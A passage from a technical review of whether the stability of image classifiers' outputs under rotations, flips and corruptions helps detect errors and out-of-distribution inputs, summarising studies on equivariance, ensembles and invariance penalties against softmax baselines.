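The image and audio experiments differ in the data, the transformations and the type of score, so the gap between their results doesn't show that transformation prediction is the better approach. The image results show only that a network trained to predict transformations often makes larger errors on unfamiliar images, at least when its training data are fairly narrow. The only evidence from these experiments that a classifier's own deviations help detection is a gain of about 5 points on one set of sounds. Kaur and colleagues didn't report the matching test on images, which would compare a CIFAR-10 classifier's outputs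 before and after a rotation.

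## Does the signal add anything to the classifier's own confidence?

In the audio test, Kaur and colleagues' deviation score beat the softmax baseline by about 5 points. But a deviation can be large just because the classifier was unsure about the original input. If a photograph gets 51% cat and 49% dog, almost any change to it can alter the predicted class, and the softmax baseline would already have flagged it. The extra forward passes are worth running only if they provide information that the original output doesn't.

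Most of the evidence concerns a classifier's errors on familiar classes rather than OOD inputs, and the answer may differ between the two. Errors are common near the boundary between two known classes, where confidence is low, but an OOD input can fall anywhere, including regions where the classifier is confident.

### A detector trained on transformed copies

Four years before iDECODe, Bahat and Shakhnarovich built a detector that could use both confidence and stability. It runs the classifier on the original image and five altered copies, including a flipped one and a blurred one. It ranks the classes by their logits for the original image and keeps the top few, such as five of the ten classes in STL-10, a set of object photographs. A small network then uses the logits of those classes for all six images to detect the classifier's errors. This network is trained on labeled images held out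 of the classifier's training, because the classifier makes too few errors to learn from on the images it was trained on.

The logits for all six images follow the original image's class order. Suppose the logits are 5 for dog and 3 for cat before a flip, and 2 for dog and 4 for cat after it. The network receives (5, 3) and (2, 4), which show that the top class changed from dog to cat. Sorting each image's logits separately would give (5, 3) and (4, 2), which would hide that change.

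The small network has two advantages over the softmax baseline, because it learns from labeled errors and also sees the transformed copies. To separate them, Bahat and Shakhnarovich trained a second version on the original image's logits alone. For errors, AUROC is the probability that a wrong answer scores higher than a right one:

| Task | Softmax baseline | Trained network, original only | Trained network, all copies |
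|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on STL-10 | 80.7% | 81.3% | 84.6% |
| Errors on CIFAR-100 | 83.4% | 84.8% | 86.4% |
| New classes in STL-10 | 71.5% | 71.6% | 76.2% |

On STL-10 errors, the supervision added 0.6 points and the copies added 3.3. On CIFAR-100, the two added similar amounts. For a stronger classifier on ImageNet, the copies raised the AUROC from 86.6% to 87.5%.

The copies therefore contain information that the original logits lack. A simple deviation score, the KL divergence after a flip, captured little of it and barely beat the baseline on STL-10 errors. The trained network could combine the change with the original confidence, and it could also learn other uses for the copies, such as averaging their logits.

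### Errors counted as novel images

The last row of the table comes from a test on new classes, in which Bahat and Shakhnarovich left two of the ten STL-10 classes, such as cars and cats, out of the classifier's training. To get training examples for the detector, they also left out each possible pair of the remaining eight classes, trained a classifier on the other six, and recorded its logits on the missing pair. They repeated the experiment with ten different pairs as the new classes, and the transformed copies helped every time. Training the detector on examples without the copies added only 0.1 points on average, so nearly all the improvement came from the copies.

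However, they also counted misclassified images of familiar classes as novel. The classifiers were right on only about 57% of familiar images, so if all ten classes were equally common in the test, about 63% of the images counted as novel were misclassified familiar ones. The improvement from 71.5% to 76.2% may therefore reflect better detection of errors more than better detection of new classes.

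A similar problem affects the test with SVHN house numbers, which made up half the images; the other half came from STL-10. About 22% of the images to detect were ordinary errors. The softmax baseline reached 81.8%. The trained detector reached 82.5% when its training examples came only from STL-10, and 89.8% when they also included CIFAR-100 images as examples of unfamiliar data. The additional 7.3 points came from this extra supervision, which iDECODe doesn't need. The test included no version without the transformed copies, so their share of the 0.7-point gain over the baseline is unknown.

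The result also depended on the classifier. For one trained with an additional penalty for errors on deliberately altered images, the baseline reached 74.5% on the same test, while the detector reached 90.2% without any OOD training examples. An estimate of what the signal adds for one classifier may therefore not hold for another.

### Averaging confidence over the copies

Two years later, *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation* (Bahat and Shakhnarovich, 2020) revised the method to work without the trained network. The revised method takes the class predicted for the original image and averages that class's probability over the original and the transformed copies. A low average suggests an error.

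This average combines confidence with a form of deviation. If p is the original probability of the predicted class, and the probability falls by d on average over n copies, then

average = p − d·n/(n + 1).

For the three images in the earlier example, with one copy each, the averages are:

| Image | Probability of "cat" before | After a quarter-turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
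| X-ray | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gravel | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.335 |

The deviation score missed the gravel, and the softmax baseline might accept the X-ray at 80% confidence. The average confidence separates both from the cat. It also rises when a copy makes the classifier more confident in the same class, whereas squared distance counts that change as a deviation.

Bahat and Shakhnarovich scored how well the average ranks errors, from 0 for the worst possible ranking to 100 for a perfect one. It improved on the softmax baseline from 93.0 to 94.1 on CIFAR-10, from 86.2 to 87.3 for the best ImageNet classifier they tested, and by much more on SVHN, from 69.0 to 83.9. With an error rate of 1% on the images it answered, the SVHN classifier could answer 56% of all images instead of 17%. The method still needed some supervision, because Bahat and Shakhnarovich chose between 13 and 40 transformations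 for each dataset with the help of labeled images.

One experiment compared two classifiers trained on STL-10, one with flipped training images and one without. Averaging over the original and a flipped copy improved the score by 1.4 points for the classifier trained without flips, but by only 0.3 points for the one trained with them. Training on flips had presumably taught that classifier to give the same answer before and after a flip, even when the answer was wrong. This complicates the advice to test with a transformation used in training, because training on the transformation also removes some of the evidence of errors. The experiment didn't include OOD images, on which the learned invariance may fail.

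### When can stability add information?

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, give a condition under which altered copies of an image are useless. Their Decision Consistency Framework applies six mild changes to an image: a 2-degree rotation, a little noise, a slight blur, JPEG compression, 10% more brightness, and 10% more contrast. Label stability is the share of copies that keep the original predicted class. The consistency score is the average of label stability and one minus the mean change in the highest probability.

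They first prove that a change of label depends on the margin, the difference between the two highest logits for the original image. If a transformation g changes the predicted class, then

margin ≤ √2 · ‖z(g(x)) − z(x)‖,

where z(x) is the list of logits and the double bars denote length. Suppose the logits are 4 for cat and 1 for dog, a margin of 3. Dog can catch up with the smallest total movement if cat falls by 1.5 and dog rises by 1.5. The length of that change is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or 2.12, and √2 times 2.12 is 3. A smaller movement can't change the label. Two images whose logits move equally far can thus behave differently just because one started with a smaller margin, which the original output already reveals.

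Label stability and confidence changes under the transformations add information only if the logits of misclassified images move differently from those of correctly classified images with exactly the same original logits. If both groups move in the same way, knowing how an image's logits moved doesn't help to tell whether it was classified correctly. No score computed from label stability and confidence changes can then beat the best score computed from the original logits alone.

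The proof works for any division of the images into two groups, including in-distribution and OOD inputs. The detection idea assumes that the proof's condition fails for these two groups. If a cat and an X-ray start with the same logits, the X-ray's logits should move further.

Kalita and Singh tested whether movement helps predict errors beyond what the margin already predicts. They divided the images in each run into ten groups with similar margins and checked whether larger movements went with wrong answers within each group. AUROC averaged 51.5%, close to chance, and was above 50% in only 37 of 84 runs. Adding movement size and label stability to a model that already used the margin improved its AUROC by 0.3 points.

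In line with this, the consistency score detected errors less well than the softmax baseline:

| Classifiers | Softmax baseline | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, pretrained on ImageNet, new last layer | 87.6% | 81.9% | 70.0% |
| Transformers, pretrained on ImageNet, new last layer | 89.1% | 85.5% | 70.7% |
| Convolutional, trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 90.4% | 78.1% |

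Label stability did worst, partly because it is a share of six copies and can take only seven values, so many images tie. Its AUROC was 50.8% among answers with at least 90% confidence, where a second signal would be most useful.

Averaging the confidence over flips and two-pixel shifts did better again, reaching 93.9% on the classifiers trained fully on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.0% for the softmax baseline. This suggests that the copies can contain extra information about errors, although part of the gain could come from information in the original logits that the highest probability doesn't use. The result is consistent with the test within margin groups, which covered only classifiers with a new last layer on a pretrained network. On 13 classifiers of that kind, averaging only matched the baseline. The fully trained classifiers are closer to the networks that iDECODe targets, because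 they learned their invariance on the same kind of images as the test set.

### When confidence itself is misleading

Stability was more useful on noisy photographs. Kalita and Singh tested the fully trained classifiers on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and found that noise made them overconfident, with an average confidence 38 percentage points above their accuracy. On four kinds of noise, the consistency score detected errors better than the margin by 5 to 11 points. A score from the blurred copy alone reached 87.8%, compared with 75.3% for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if the answer changes after blurring, the noise probably produced the original answer.

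This advantage was specific to noise. On blurred images, the consistency score did about 4 points worse than the margin. A user who doesn't know how the images are damaged would need a rule for combining the two, but such a rule didn't transfer well to an unfamiliar type of corruption. When a model learned to combine stability and confidence from the other types of corruption, stability added only 0.2 points on noise, compared with 6.7 points when the training data included other kinds of noise. Under the convention that a damaged photograph of a dog is still in-distribution, these results concern errors rather than OOD detection.

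### Predicting which photographs will fail later

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, used corrupted copies of ImageNet photographs to predict which photographs a classifier would get wrong when someone photographed them again from a screen or a print. The classifier had labeled all the originals correctly. Retaking photographs is slow, so a tester may want to start with those most likely to fail.

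Each photograph had 18 digitally corrupted copies, one for each combination of nine corruption types and two strengths, and the probability of the correct class was averaged over the copies. The table gives the share of failures found by retaking the 20% of photographs with the lowest scores, averaged over 44 classifiers and the milder recapture conditions. Retaking a random 20% of photographs would find 20% of the failures.

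| Score | Failures found, screen | Failures found, print |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the original | 58% | 36% |
| Average over 18 shifts, flips and similar changes | 60% | 37% |
| Average over 18 corrupted copies | 67% | 45% |

The corrupted copies clearly added information to the original confidence. To check that this information came from the individual photographs, Wei and colleagues swapped the scores between photographs of the same class. The AUROC then fell from about 85% to 55% for screens and from 80% to 58% for prints.

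The drop in confidence alone usually predicted failures less well than the average, with an AUROC 8.6 points lower for screens and 2.0 points lower for prints. For prints, however, the drop identified more failures than the average when testers could retake only 10% of the photographs. A model that used both the original confidence and the average differed from the average alone by at most one point, as expected if the average already includes most of the information in the original confidence.

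The choice of copies also mattered. Geometric changes and small changes in brightness, which are closer to the transformations used to test equivariance, barely improved on confidence. The corruptions worked better, probably because they resemble the damage a camera does to an image, but they also changed the classifiers' outputs by different amounts, so Wei and colleagues couldn't isolate the reason. Under the harshest print conditions, even the corrupted copies gave an AUROC of only 51.2%. All the photographs were of familiar classes, so this experiment doesn't test OOD detection either.

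### What stability adds for OOD inputs

Kalita and Singh also tested their score on OOD images, using 14 classifiers fully trained on CIFAR-10. The consistency score had a lower AUROC than the softmax baseline on both house numbers (84.1% vs. 89.0%) and CIFAR-100 (84.4% vs. 85.3%). A version that used only the noisy copy reached 91.0% on house numbers but did slightly worse than the baseline on CIFAR-100.

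These comparisons show which score is better alone, but a weaker score can still help in combination. *TriScore* gives more direct evidence. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, combined three scores for ImageNet classifiers that had already finished training:

- **Energy** measures the overall level of the logits: −log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)). Logits of 4 and 1 give −4.05, while logits of 1 and −2 give −1.05, although the softmax probabilities are the same. A higher energy suggests an OOD input.
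- **The boundary probe** estimates how little the features in a late layer would have to change to close the gap between the highest logit and the average of the next four.
- **Transform consistency** compares the output on the original with the outputs on a flipped copy and a slightly cropped copy. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean KL divergence of two outputs from their average.

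The detector puts each score on a common scale using familiar images, then gives more weight to whichever is unusually high for the input. To see what each part contributed, Gursoy and Mansard also tried simpler combinations with equal weights. Averaged over four classifiers, the AUROCs were:

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 77.2% | 87.3% | 82.3% |
| Consistency alone | 75.9% | 82.1% | 79.0% |
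| Energy and boundary probe | 78.0% | 85.7% | 81.9% |
| All three, equal weights | 77.7% | 88.1% | 82.9% |
| TriScore (adaptive weights) | 77.5% | 87.8% | 82.7% |

Adding consistency to the other two scores raised the mean by 1.0 point. The gain came entirely from far-OOD images and from the two transformers. The near-OOD result fell slightly, and the mean fell by less than a point for both convolutional networks. With the threshold set to catch 95% of OOD images, adding consistency reduced the share of familiar images flagged by mistake from 58.9% to 53.5%. This improvement is more noticeable, but a detector that flags over half of familiar images is still impractical.

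The complete detector was only 0.4 points better than the softmax baseline on average, perhaps partly because its parts overlap. On familiar images, the rank correlation between transform consistency and the boundary probe ranged from 0.68 to 0.89 across classifiers, and the boundary probe was strongly related to softmax confidence.

The results for the boundary probe are also inconsistent. Its AUROC alone was 76.8% in the experiment on combinations, but the detailed results of a separate comparison average 83.5%, which is higher than the complete detector's AUROC. If the second figure is right, consistency may add nothing to a good measure of the margin.

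Gursoy and Mansard designed TriScore mainly for images altered to fool the classifier. On these images, adding consistency with equal weights lowered the AUROC from 64.0% to 61.9%, and adaptive weights raised it to 65.8%. They didn't report results for the other two scores alone with adaptive weights, so the improvement over 64.0% may come from the weighting and not from consistency.

Detection performance depends on how stability is measured. Counting label changes gave an average AUROC of 63.3% over the five OOD test sets, while comparing the full probabilities gave 78.7%. The weak results for label stability in other work are therefore partly due to a crude measure.

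A more decisive test would apply Kalita and Singh's method to OOD inputs. It would compare familiar and unfamiliar images with similar original logits to see whether the unfamiliar ones deviate more. If they didn't, a detector could get the same information from a single forward pass.

### When are the extra passes worth it?

To detect errors on ordinary images, a user should start with the highest probability or the margin, which require no extra passes. If there is time for a few more passes, averaging the predicted class's probability over transformed copies is a better use of them than measuring disagreement. In most of these experiments, the gain was one or two points. Running six copies and the original requires seven passes, which took 8 to 15 times as long as a single pass in Kalita and Singh's timings.

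For OOD inputs, a better score from one forward pass may help more than running extra copies of the input through the network. In Gursoy and Mansard's comparison, GEN, which uses only the class probabilities from one pass, averaged 86.2%. CADRef, which compares an image's internal features with those typical of its predicted class, averaged 87.1%. Both beat TriScore, which needs three forward passes and three partial backward passes, by more than three points. Unlike GEN, CADRef requires access to the training data. A user could add stability to one of these scores and keep the addition only if it improves results on realistic unfamiliar inputs.

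A user who adds a deviation test as a second check also has to allow for its false alarms. If the confidence test and the deviation test each have a false-alarm rate of 5%, flagging every input that fails either one can raise the overall rate to as much as 10%. Setting both to 2.5% keeps the total within 5%, but each test then catches fewer OOD inputs. To make up for this loss, the deviation test has to catch enough of the OOD inputs that the classifier labels with high confidence.

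Skipping the copies when the classifier is very confident saves computation, but it is better suited to finding errors than to detecting OOD inputs. Kalita and Singh use calibration images to find a margin so large that a change of label is unlikely. At a risk level of 5%, their rule covered 23% of familiar images, and no more than 0.3% of images in any run were both covered and changed label. The classifier was right on 98.9% of the covered images, so testing them would find few errors. But the guarantee doesn't apply to OOD inputs, which can also have large margins, such as an X-ray that the classifier labels a cat with 99% confidence. Skipping confident inputs would exclude the OOD inputs that the softmax baseline misses, which are the main reason to run a deviation test.

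The passes are easiest to justify when testing or reviewing each input takes a lot of work. Running a classifier on 18 corrupted copies of an image is quick compared with printing and rephotographing it, and in Wei and colleagues' experiment it helped testers find more failures with the same number of photographs. Similarly, if a doctor has to review every flagged scan, even a small improvement in the ranking could save enough of the doctor's time to justify the computation, provided that the user has confirmed the improvement on similar scans.

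## Which unfamiliar inputs go undetected?

If a classifier trained on cats and dogs confidently labels an X-ray a cat, a deviation test can flag the X-ray as unfamiliar only if rotating it changes the output. The output may stay the same because the network barely responds to the X-ray, because the invariance it learned from cats and dogs extends to X-rays, or because its design or training makes it invariant on every input.

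### Networks that ignore their input

A network that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly invariant. Kvinge and colleagues found something close to this in untrained networks. They compared three groups of ten convolutional networks. One group was untrained, one was trained on randomly rotated MNIST digits, and one was trained on the same digits but also had equivariance to 45-degree rotations built in. They then rotated other images, including noisy and blurry digits, digits with light and dark swapped, handwritten characters from many scripts, and grayscale CIFAR-10 photographs.

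The first measure was how far the output probabilities for each rotated copy were from the average over the orbit. The untrained networks were by far the most invariant, followed by those with built-in equivariance and then those trained with augmentation alone. The second measure was how far the features just before the final layer moved, divided by the typical distance between the features of different images. On this measure the untrained networks were clearly the least invariant.

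Both results make sense if an untrained network barely distinguishes one image from another. Suppose rotating an image moves its features by 0.010, and replacing it with a different image moves them by 0.012. The features barely move in either case, so the network looks invariant to rotation. But rotation moves them 83% as far as a different image does, so the network has not learned that the rotated copy shows the same thing.

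Kvinge and colleagues warn that a trained network could appear invariant on images far from its training data because it is insensitive to changes in them.

### Trained networks that fall back on a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that trained networks tend to become insensitive to unfamiliar inputs. Across eight datasets of images and text, predictions moved toward a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that prediction assigns each class a probability equal to its share of the training examples.

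They traced this to the size of the signal inside the network. Each layer multiplies its input by weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. The weights respond more strongly to features of training images than to those of unfamiliar images. The signal from an unfamiliar image therefore shrinks from layer to layer until the biases mostly determine the output.

Suppose 70% of the training photographs show cats. The biases alone then give a logit gap of about 0.85 in favor of "cat", which corresponds to a probability of 70%. The signal from the image adds to this gap or subtracts from it:

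| Image | Signal, upright | Signal, sideways | "Cat", upright | "Cat", sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4.0 | 2.0 | 99.2% | 94.5% |
| X-ray | 2.0 | −2.0 | 94.5% | 24.0% |
| Television static | 0.1 | −0.1 | 72.1% | 67.9% |

A deviation test would miss the static. Its signal reverses completely, as the X-ray's does, but is so weak that the probability changes less than it does for the cat.

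The softmax baseline would probably catch the input in this example, because 72% is low for this classifier. It might miss such an input if the classes are very unequal. If 95% of the X-rays used to train a medical classifier show healthy lungs, the fallback prediction is 95% healthy at every angle, which is confident and stable. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that a plausible constant fallback prediction is in some ways more dangerous than one that is visibly out of range, because it arouses less suspicion.

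It's unclear how often a network falls back to a constant prediction on new classes. Most of Kang and colleagues' tests kept the classes and changed the style or quality of the images, for example from photographs to sketches. They also rotated digits for a network trained only on upright ones, and its predictions moved toward the constant as the angle grew. But they didn't transform images that were already unfamiliar. Lyle and colleagues' digit network became more variable on rotated images of clothing during training, which doesn't fit a complete fallback. Deviations may therefore grow as inputs start to differ from the training data, then shrink once the inputs are so different that they produce little signal.

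A detector that compares outputs can miss an unfamiliar input if the network's output doesn't change when the input is transformed. Detectors that predict the transformation should be less vulnerable to this problem. If a network that predicts one of four rotations falls back on a constant output, it gives each rotation a probability of 25%. The cross-entropy is then 1.39, compared with 0.16 for a familiar cat whose rotation the network predicts with 85% confidence, so the unfamiliar input gets a much higher score.

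### Images that the transformation doesn't change

Some inputs give no deviation because the test's transformation leaves them unchanged. Kvinge and colleagues point out that a constant image stays the same when rotated. If someone leaves the cap on a camera lens, the detector receives the same black square at every angle, so any network will give identical outputs. A quarter-turn also leaves a centered pattern with fourfold symmetry unchanged, such as the pattern on some floor tiles.

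Transformation prediction also has an advantage on inputs that look the same after rotation, such as a black square. The four rotated copies are identical, so the network must give the same four probabilities for each, and its average cross-entropy over the four rotations is at least ln 4, or about 1.39. To catch such inputs, a detector that compares outputs would need a transformation that changes them. Masking part of the image could work for a floor tile, but it would not help much with a black square if the mask is also black.

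### Invariance that carries over

An unfamiliar input can also go undetected because the network's learned equivariance still holds for it. In Kvinge and colleagues' feature measurements, the augmented networks were much closer to the networks with built-in equivariance than to the untrained ones, even on images unlike digits. The researchers conclude that learned invariance "mildly generalizes" to OOD data.

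This seems to conflict with the rapid decay that Moskalev and colleagues saw as digits turned into clothing, but the experiments differed in several ways:

| | Kvinge and colleagues | Moskalev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Convolutional, six blocks | Perceptron, five layers |
| Rotations tested | Multiples of 45 degrees | Multiples of 90 degrees |
| Unfamiliar images | Altered digits, other characters, photographs | Blends of digits and clothing |
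| Main measure | Features, relative to the spread between images | Output probabilities |
| Compared with | Untrained networks | The same network on digits |

The last two differences matter most for detection. Suppose a trained network's relative feature error is 0.2 on digits and 0.5 on photographs, while an untrained network's is 0.9 on photographs. The invariance has carried over to photographs in the sense that 0.5 is well below 0.9, but a detector could still use the gap between 0.2 and 0.5. Moskalev and colleagues saw the decay at the output, where Kvinge and colleagues' augmented networks were the least invariant of the three kinds.

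The choice of layer also matters. After two blocks, the augmented networks' feature maps were generally less equivariant on unfamiliar images than on digits, but after five blocks the difference was negligible. A detector that compares feature maps might therefore find a signal in an early layer but miss it in a later one. However, early layers also respond to fine detail, which changes more under rotation whether or not the image is familiar.

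The training data also affects how far the invariance extends to unfamiliar inputs. Gerken and Kessel trained convolutional networks on images of clothing in four orientations and tested them on handwritten digits. On average, about 80% of the rotated digits got the same label as the unrotated digit. A detector that flagged inputs whose label changed after one random rotation would therefore miss about four digits in five, though changes in the predicted probabilities could still reveal some of them.

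### Built-in equivariance

If a network is exactly equivariant by construction, the score is zero for every input, familiar or not. Using conformal p-values doesn't change this, because every calibration score ties with the new input's score. With k calibration examples, p = (k + 1)/(k + 1) = 1, so the detector never flags anything.

Real networks with built-in equivariance may still produce small deviations. A quarter-turn moves each pixel exactly onto another pixel's position, but a 45-degree turn doesn't, so software has to interpolate the new values. Gerken and Kessel compared several ways of making a clothing classifier equivariant. The table gives the share of rotated digits that kept the label of the unrotated digit:

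| Method | 4 rotations | 8 rotations | 16 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, one network | 80% | 82% | 78% |
| Augmentation, average of several networks | 95% | 96% | 95% |
| Built-in equivariance | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Turning each image to a standard angle first | 100% | 92% | 76% |

The two methods with an exact guarantee were perfectly equivariant for quarter-turns but not for finer rotations. A detector could measure the error that remains at finer rotations, but this would be a poor test of familiarity because the error comes from interpolation. It is likely to be larger for a sharp photograph of a cat than for a smooth X-ray, whichever kind of image the network was trained on.

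If a classifier is equivariant to some transformations by design, such as rotations, a user could test others, such as flips or masks. The network may have learned its response to these from the training data, and that response can still fail on unfamiliar inputs. The user could also run a separate network with only learned equivariance, as Kaur and colleagues did for images.

### Penalizing changes during training

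Training can also produce invariance that holds far beyond the training data. Moskalev and colleagues added a penalty to the usual loss:

total loss = classification loss + ν · logit invariance error,

where ν sets the strength of the penalty. They increased it until the network relied on nearly the same parts of a digit at every angle. The results for rotations and sideways shifts were:

| Transformation | Training | Accuracy | Logit invariance error |
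|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Augmentation only | 94.0% | 98.6 |
| Rotation | With penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 |
| Shift | Augmentation only | 96.2% | 50.8 |
| Shift | With penalty | 93.1% | 0.01 |

The invariance error also stayed low as the inputs changed gradually from digits to clothing, so a detector that used this network would have little to measure. The classifier's invariance reduced its accuracy by 6.1 percentage points on rotated digits and 3.1 on shifted ones.

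Moskalev and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to what they call spectral decay, in which the network becomes invariant to rotation by becoming less sensitive to any change in its input. They support this with a proposition about a linear network, h(x) = Wx, trained only to reduce the invariance error for one transformation g. Let d = x − g(x) be the difference between an input and its transformed copy. The error is half the squared length of Wd, and gradient descent in very small steps gives

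W(t) = W(0) · exp(−t·d·dᵀ),

where t is the training time. The exponential shrinks the network's response to changes in the direction of d and leaves its response to changes at right angles to d as it was. The largest singular value of W, which is the most that W can stretch any input, therefore cannot increase.

In the earlier two-pixel example, swapping the pixels of (1, 0) gives (0, 1), so d = (1, −1). Training changes the weights from (3, 1) to (2, 2). The response to d falls from 2 to 0, and the largest singular value, here the length of the weight vector, falls from 3.16 to 2.83. But the response to brightening both pixels by one unit stays at 4. So the proposition puts a limit on the network's sensitivity but doesn't show that sensitivity falls in every direction. It also leaves out the classification loss, which pushes the network to respond to its input.

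Evidence for the broader claim comes from the real networks, where Moskalev and colleagues measured the largest singular value of the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each pixel. A small value means no slight change to the image can move the logits much. This value was considerably smaller in the penalized networks than in those trained with augmentation alone, for both rotations and shifts.

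They found this with three versions of the penalty, one of which divides the logit change by the size of the logits. Smaller logits can't explain the result for that version. Halving all the logits would cut the ordinary penalty to a quarter without making the network more invariant in relative terms, but it would leave the divided penalty unchanged.

A penalty of this kind can therefore leave unfamiliar inputs undetected in two ways, by extending the invariance to them and by weakening the network's response to all inputs. The penalty may not always reduce accuracy, since Moskalev and colleagues used small perceptrons and a strong one. Nordenfors and Flinth (2025), in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, show in theory that combining augmentation with regularization can make the trained model itself equivariant.

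### Averages over many networks

Averaging networks removes the signal in a different way. Gerken and Kessel proved that the average is equivariant on every input at any point in training, even before training starts. Their proof assumes infinite width, full augmentation, a finite group of transformations (such as the four quarter-turns), a squared-error loss and common kinds of layer, including convolutional and fully connected ones.

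*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) drops the assumption of infinite width and gives a more intuitive reason for the result. If we rotate all of a convolutional network's filters by 90 degrees and rearrange the later weights to match, the new network gives the same output on an upright image as the original gives on the image rotated the other way. If the starting weights come from a symmetric random distribution, the two networks are equally likely. Training on all orientations affects both in the same way, so they remain equally likely afterwards.

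Suppose there are only two orientations. One network gives an X-ray a 90% probability of "cat" when upright and 40% when sideways. A second network gives 40% when upright and 90% when sideways. Each network deviates by 50 percentage points, but their average is 65% at both angles. The average can be invariant without either network being invariant, so single networks can still deviate on unfamiliar inputs.

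The proof also covers ordinary training on small random batches with random augmentation. Its main condition on the architecture is that transforming the weights must give another network of the same type. Square filters meet this condition for 90-degree rotations, but filters with a lopsided shape don't.

At infinite width, the average becomes the same function as a network with built-in equivariance. *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) proves this for squared-error losses, apart from small corrections that depend on the training step size.

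Real ensembles are finite, so their members' deviations don't cancel completely. Gerken and Kessel tested this on the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins whose energy doesn't change under a quarter-turn. They trained networks to predict the energy of five-by-five grids with spins of +1 or −1. For OOD inputs, they drew the spins from a distribution with a standard deviation of 20. Individual networks' predictions varied over the four rotations by 82% of a typical energy. For large ensembles of wide networks, the variation was about 0.8%.

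This hundredfold drop is about what one would expect if the 10,000 members of the largest ensemble made independent errors, because the average of such errors shrinks with the square root of their number. An ensemble of five would reduce the deviation only by a factor of about 2.2, so ensembles of the usual size should weaken the signal without removing it.

Even a small deviation on unfamiliar inputs can be larger than the deviation on familiar ones. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* reports a test with 1,000 small convolutional networks trained on digits in four orientations. The label from their averaged prediction almost always stayed the same after a rotation, even on CIFAR-10 photographs. However, the KL divergence between outputs for different rotations was about 0.03 on the photographs and 0.004 on digits. A calibrated detector might therefore separate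 the two, although these averages don't show how much the individual scores overlap.

Measuring each network's deviation separately and averaging the results avoids the cancellation. In the two-network example, this gives 50 points instead of zero. However, the two networks also disagree by 50 points about the upright X-ray alone. When an ensemble's members form matched sets like this, transforming the input gives much the same information as checking whether the members disagree, and that check requires no transformed copies.

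### Does robustness always remove the signal?

Built-in equivariance, invariance penalties and large ensembles all make a classifier more reliable when a camera is tilted, but they can also make a rotation-based detector less useful. A user who updates the classifier to handle rotated images better should therefore test the detector again. Recalibrating the detector will restore its false-alarm rate, but not a signal that the update has removed.

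Detection gets worse when a classifier's invariance improves proportionally more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. If the deviation falls from 0.02 to 0.002 on familiar images and from 0.2 to 0.02 on unfamiliar ones, the AUROC can stay the same. If it falls only on familiar images, detection improves. Gruver and colleagues measured hundreds of pretrained image classifiers and found that larger and more accurate ones tended to be more equivariant, whatever their architecture. They used ordinary ImageNet test images, so their result covers only familiar inputs.

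### Models trained on very broad data

This could happen in models trained on huge, varied image collections. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, and Meta trained DINOv2 on 142 million unlabeled images, according to *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026). Few everyday pictures would be completely unlike anything in these collections. Since varied clothing images produced invariance that carried over to digits, these models might respond to most new pictures as they do to familiar ones.

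But they don't learn every invariance. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested whether DINOv2's features move with the image. The experiment transformed photographs, extracted the features, moved them back to their original positions and used them to label each region of the picture. The score measures the overlap with the correct regions, with 1 being perfect:

| Transformation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.762 |
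| Shift | 0.760 |
| Upside-down flip | 0.476 |
| Quarter-turn | 0.456 |

Shifts made almost no difference, but flips and quarter-turns caused large errors on familiar photographs. A detector that rotated images would therefore measure large deviations even on familiar inputs, and unfamiliar ones would have to deviate more to be detected.

One could instead try to learn the rule g' by which the features change. *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (2026) fitted linear rules to predict DINOv2's features after a transformation from its features beforehand. The rules explained 71–80% of the variation for shifts, 43–45% for rotations in the image plane, and only 27–36% for rotations that turn the object away from the viewer. With so much unexplained, a large error for one image could mean that the image is unfamiliar or just that the rule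 is poor.

The training method may matter as much as the amount of data. Kvinge and colleagues compared four pretrained networks of similar design on ImageNet photographs flipped left to right. SimCLR, whose training explicitly rewards similar features for altered copies of an image, was the most invariant. It was more invariant than a classifier trained on a larger labeled collection. They also trained four common architectures to recognize ships from above, starting from either ImageNet weights or random ones. When the networks started from ImageNet weights, their features were less invariant to rotation, perhaps because ImageNet shows most objects the right way up.

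Each of these measurements used one kind of image, so they don't show whether deviations grow on unfamiliar inputs. Qiu and colleagues varied familiarity, with mixed results. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts pictures and text, recognized 71% of Greek characters but only 4% of Braille characters when shown a smaller copy. This suggests that broad training doesn't make invariance universal, although Braille consists of small dots that may disappear when the image shrinks. When images were rotated, the features from the model's image encoder stayed relatively similar even at large angles, as did those from another encoder, SigLIP. A detector would need unfamiliar scripts to lose more similarity than familiar ones, but as noted earlier, they didn't do so consistently.

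## Which familiar inputs are flagged by mistake?

A deviation test flags a familiar input if transforming the input changes the classifier's output by an unusually large amount. Conformal calibration limits how often this happens on average, but most of the false alarms can still come from a few kinds of input. Inputs from rare classes are especially at risk of being flagged, because the classifier has trained on few examples of them.

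### Invariance on rare classes

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested whether a network that learns to ignore rotation on common classes also ignores it on rare ones. They used Kuzushiji-49, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, and removed images until the largest class had 4,828 training examples and the smallest had five. They then rotated each remaining image once, by a random angle. In two other versions of the dataset, they varied the background brightness or the stroke thickness instead. They made 30 training sets for each version and changed which classes were common, so that a few unusually difficult characters couldn't explain the results.

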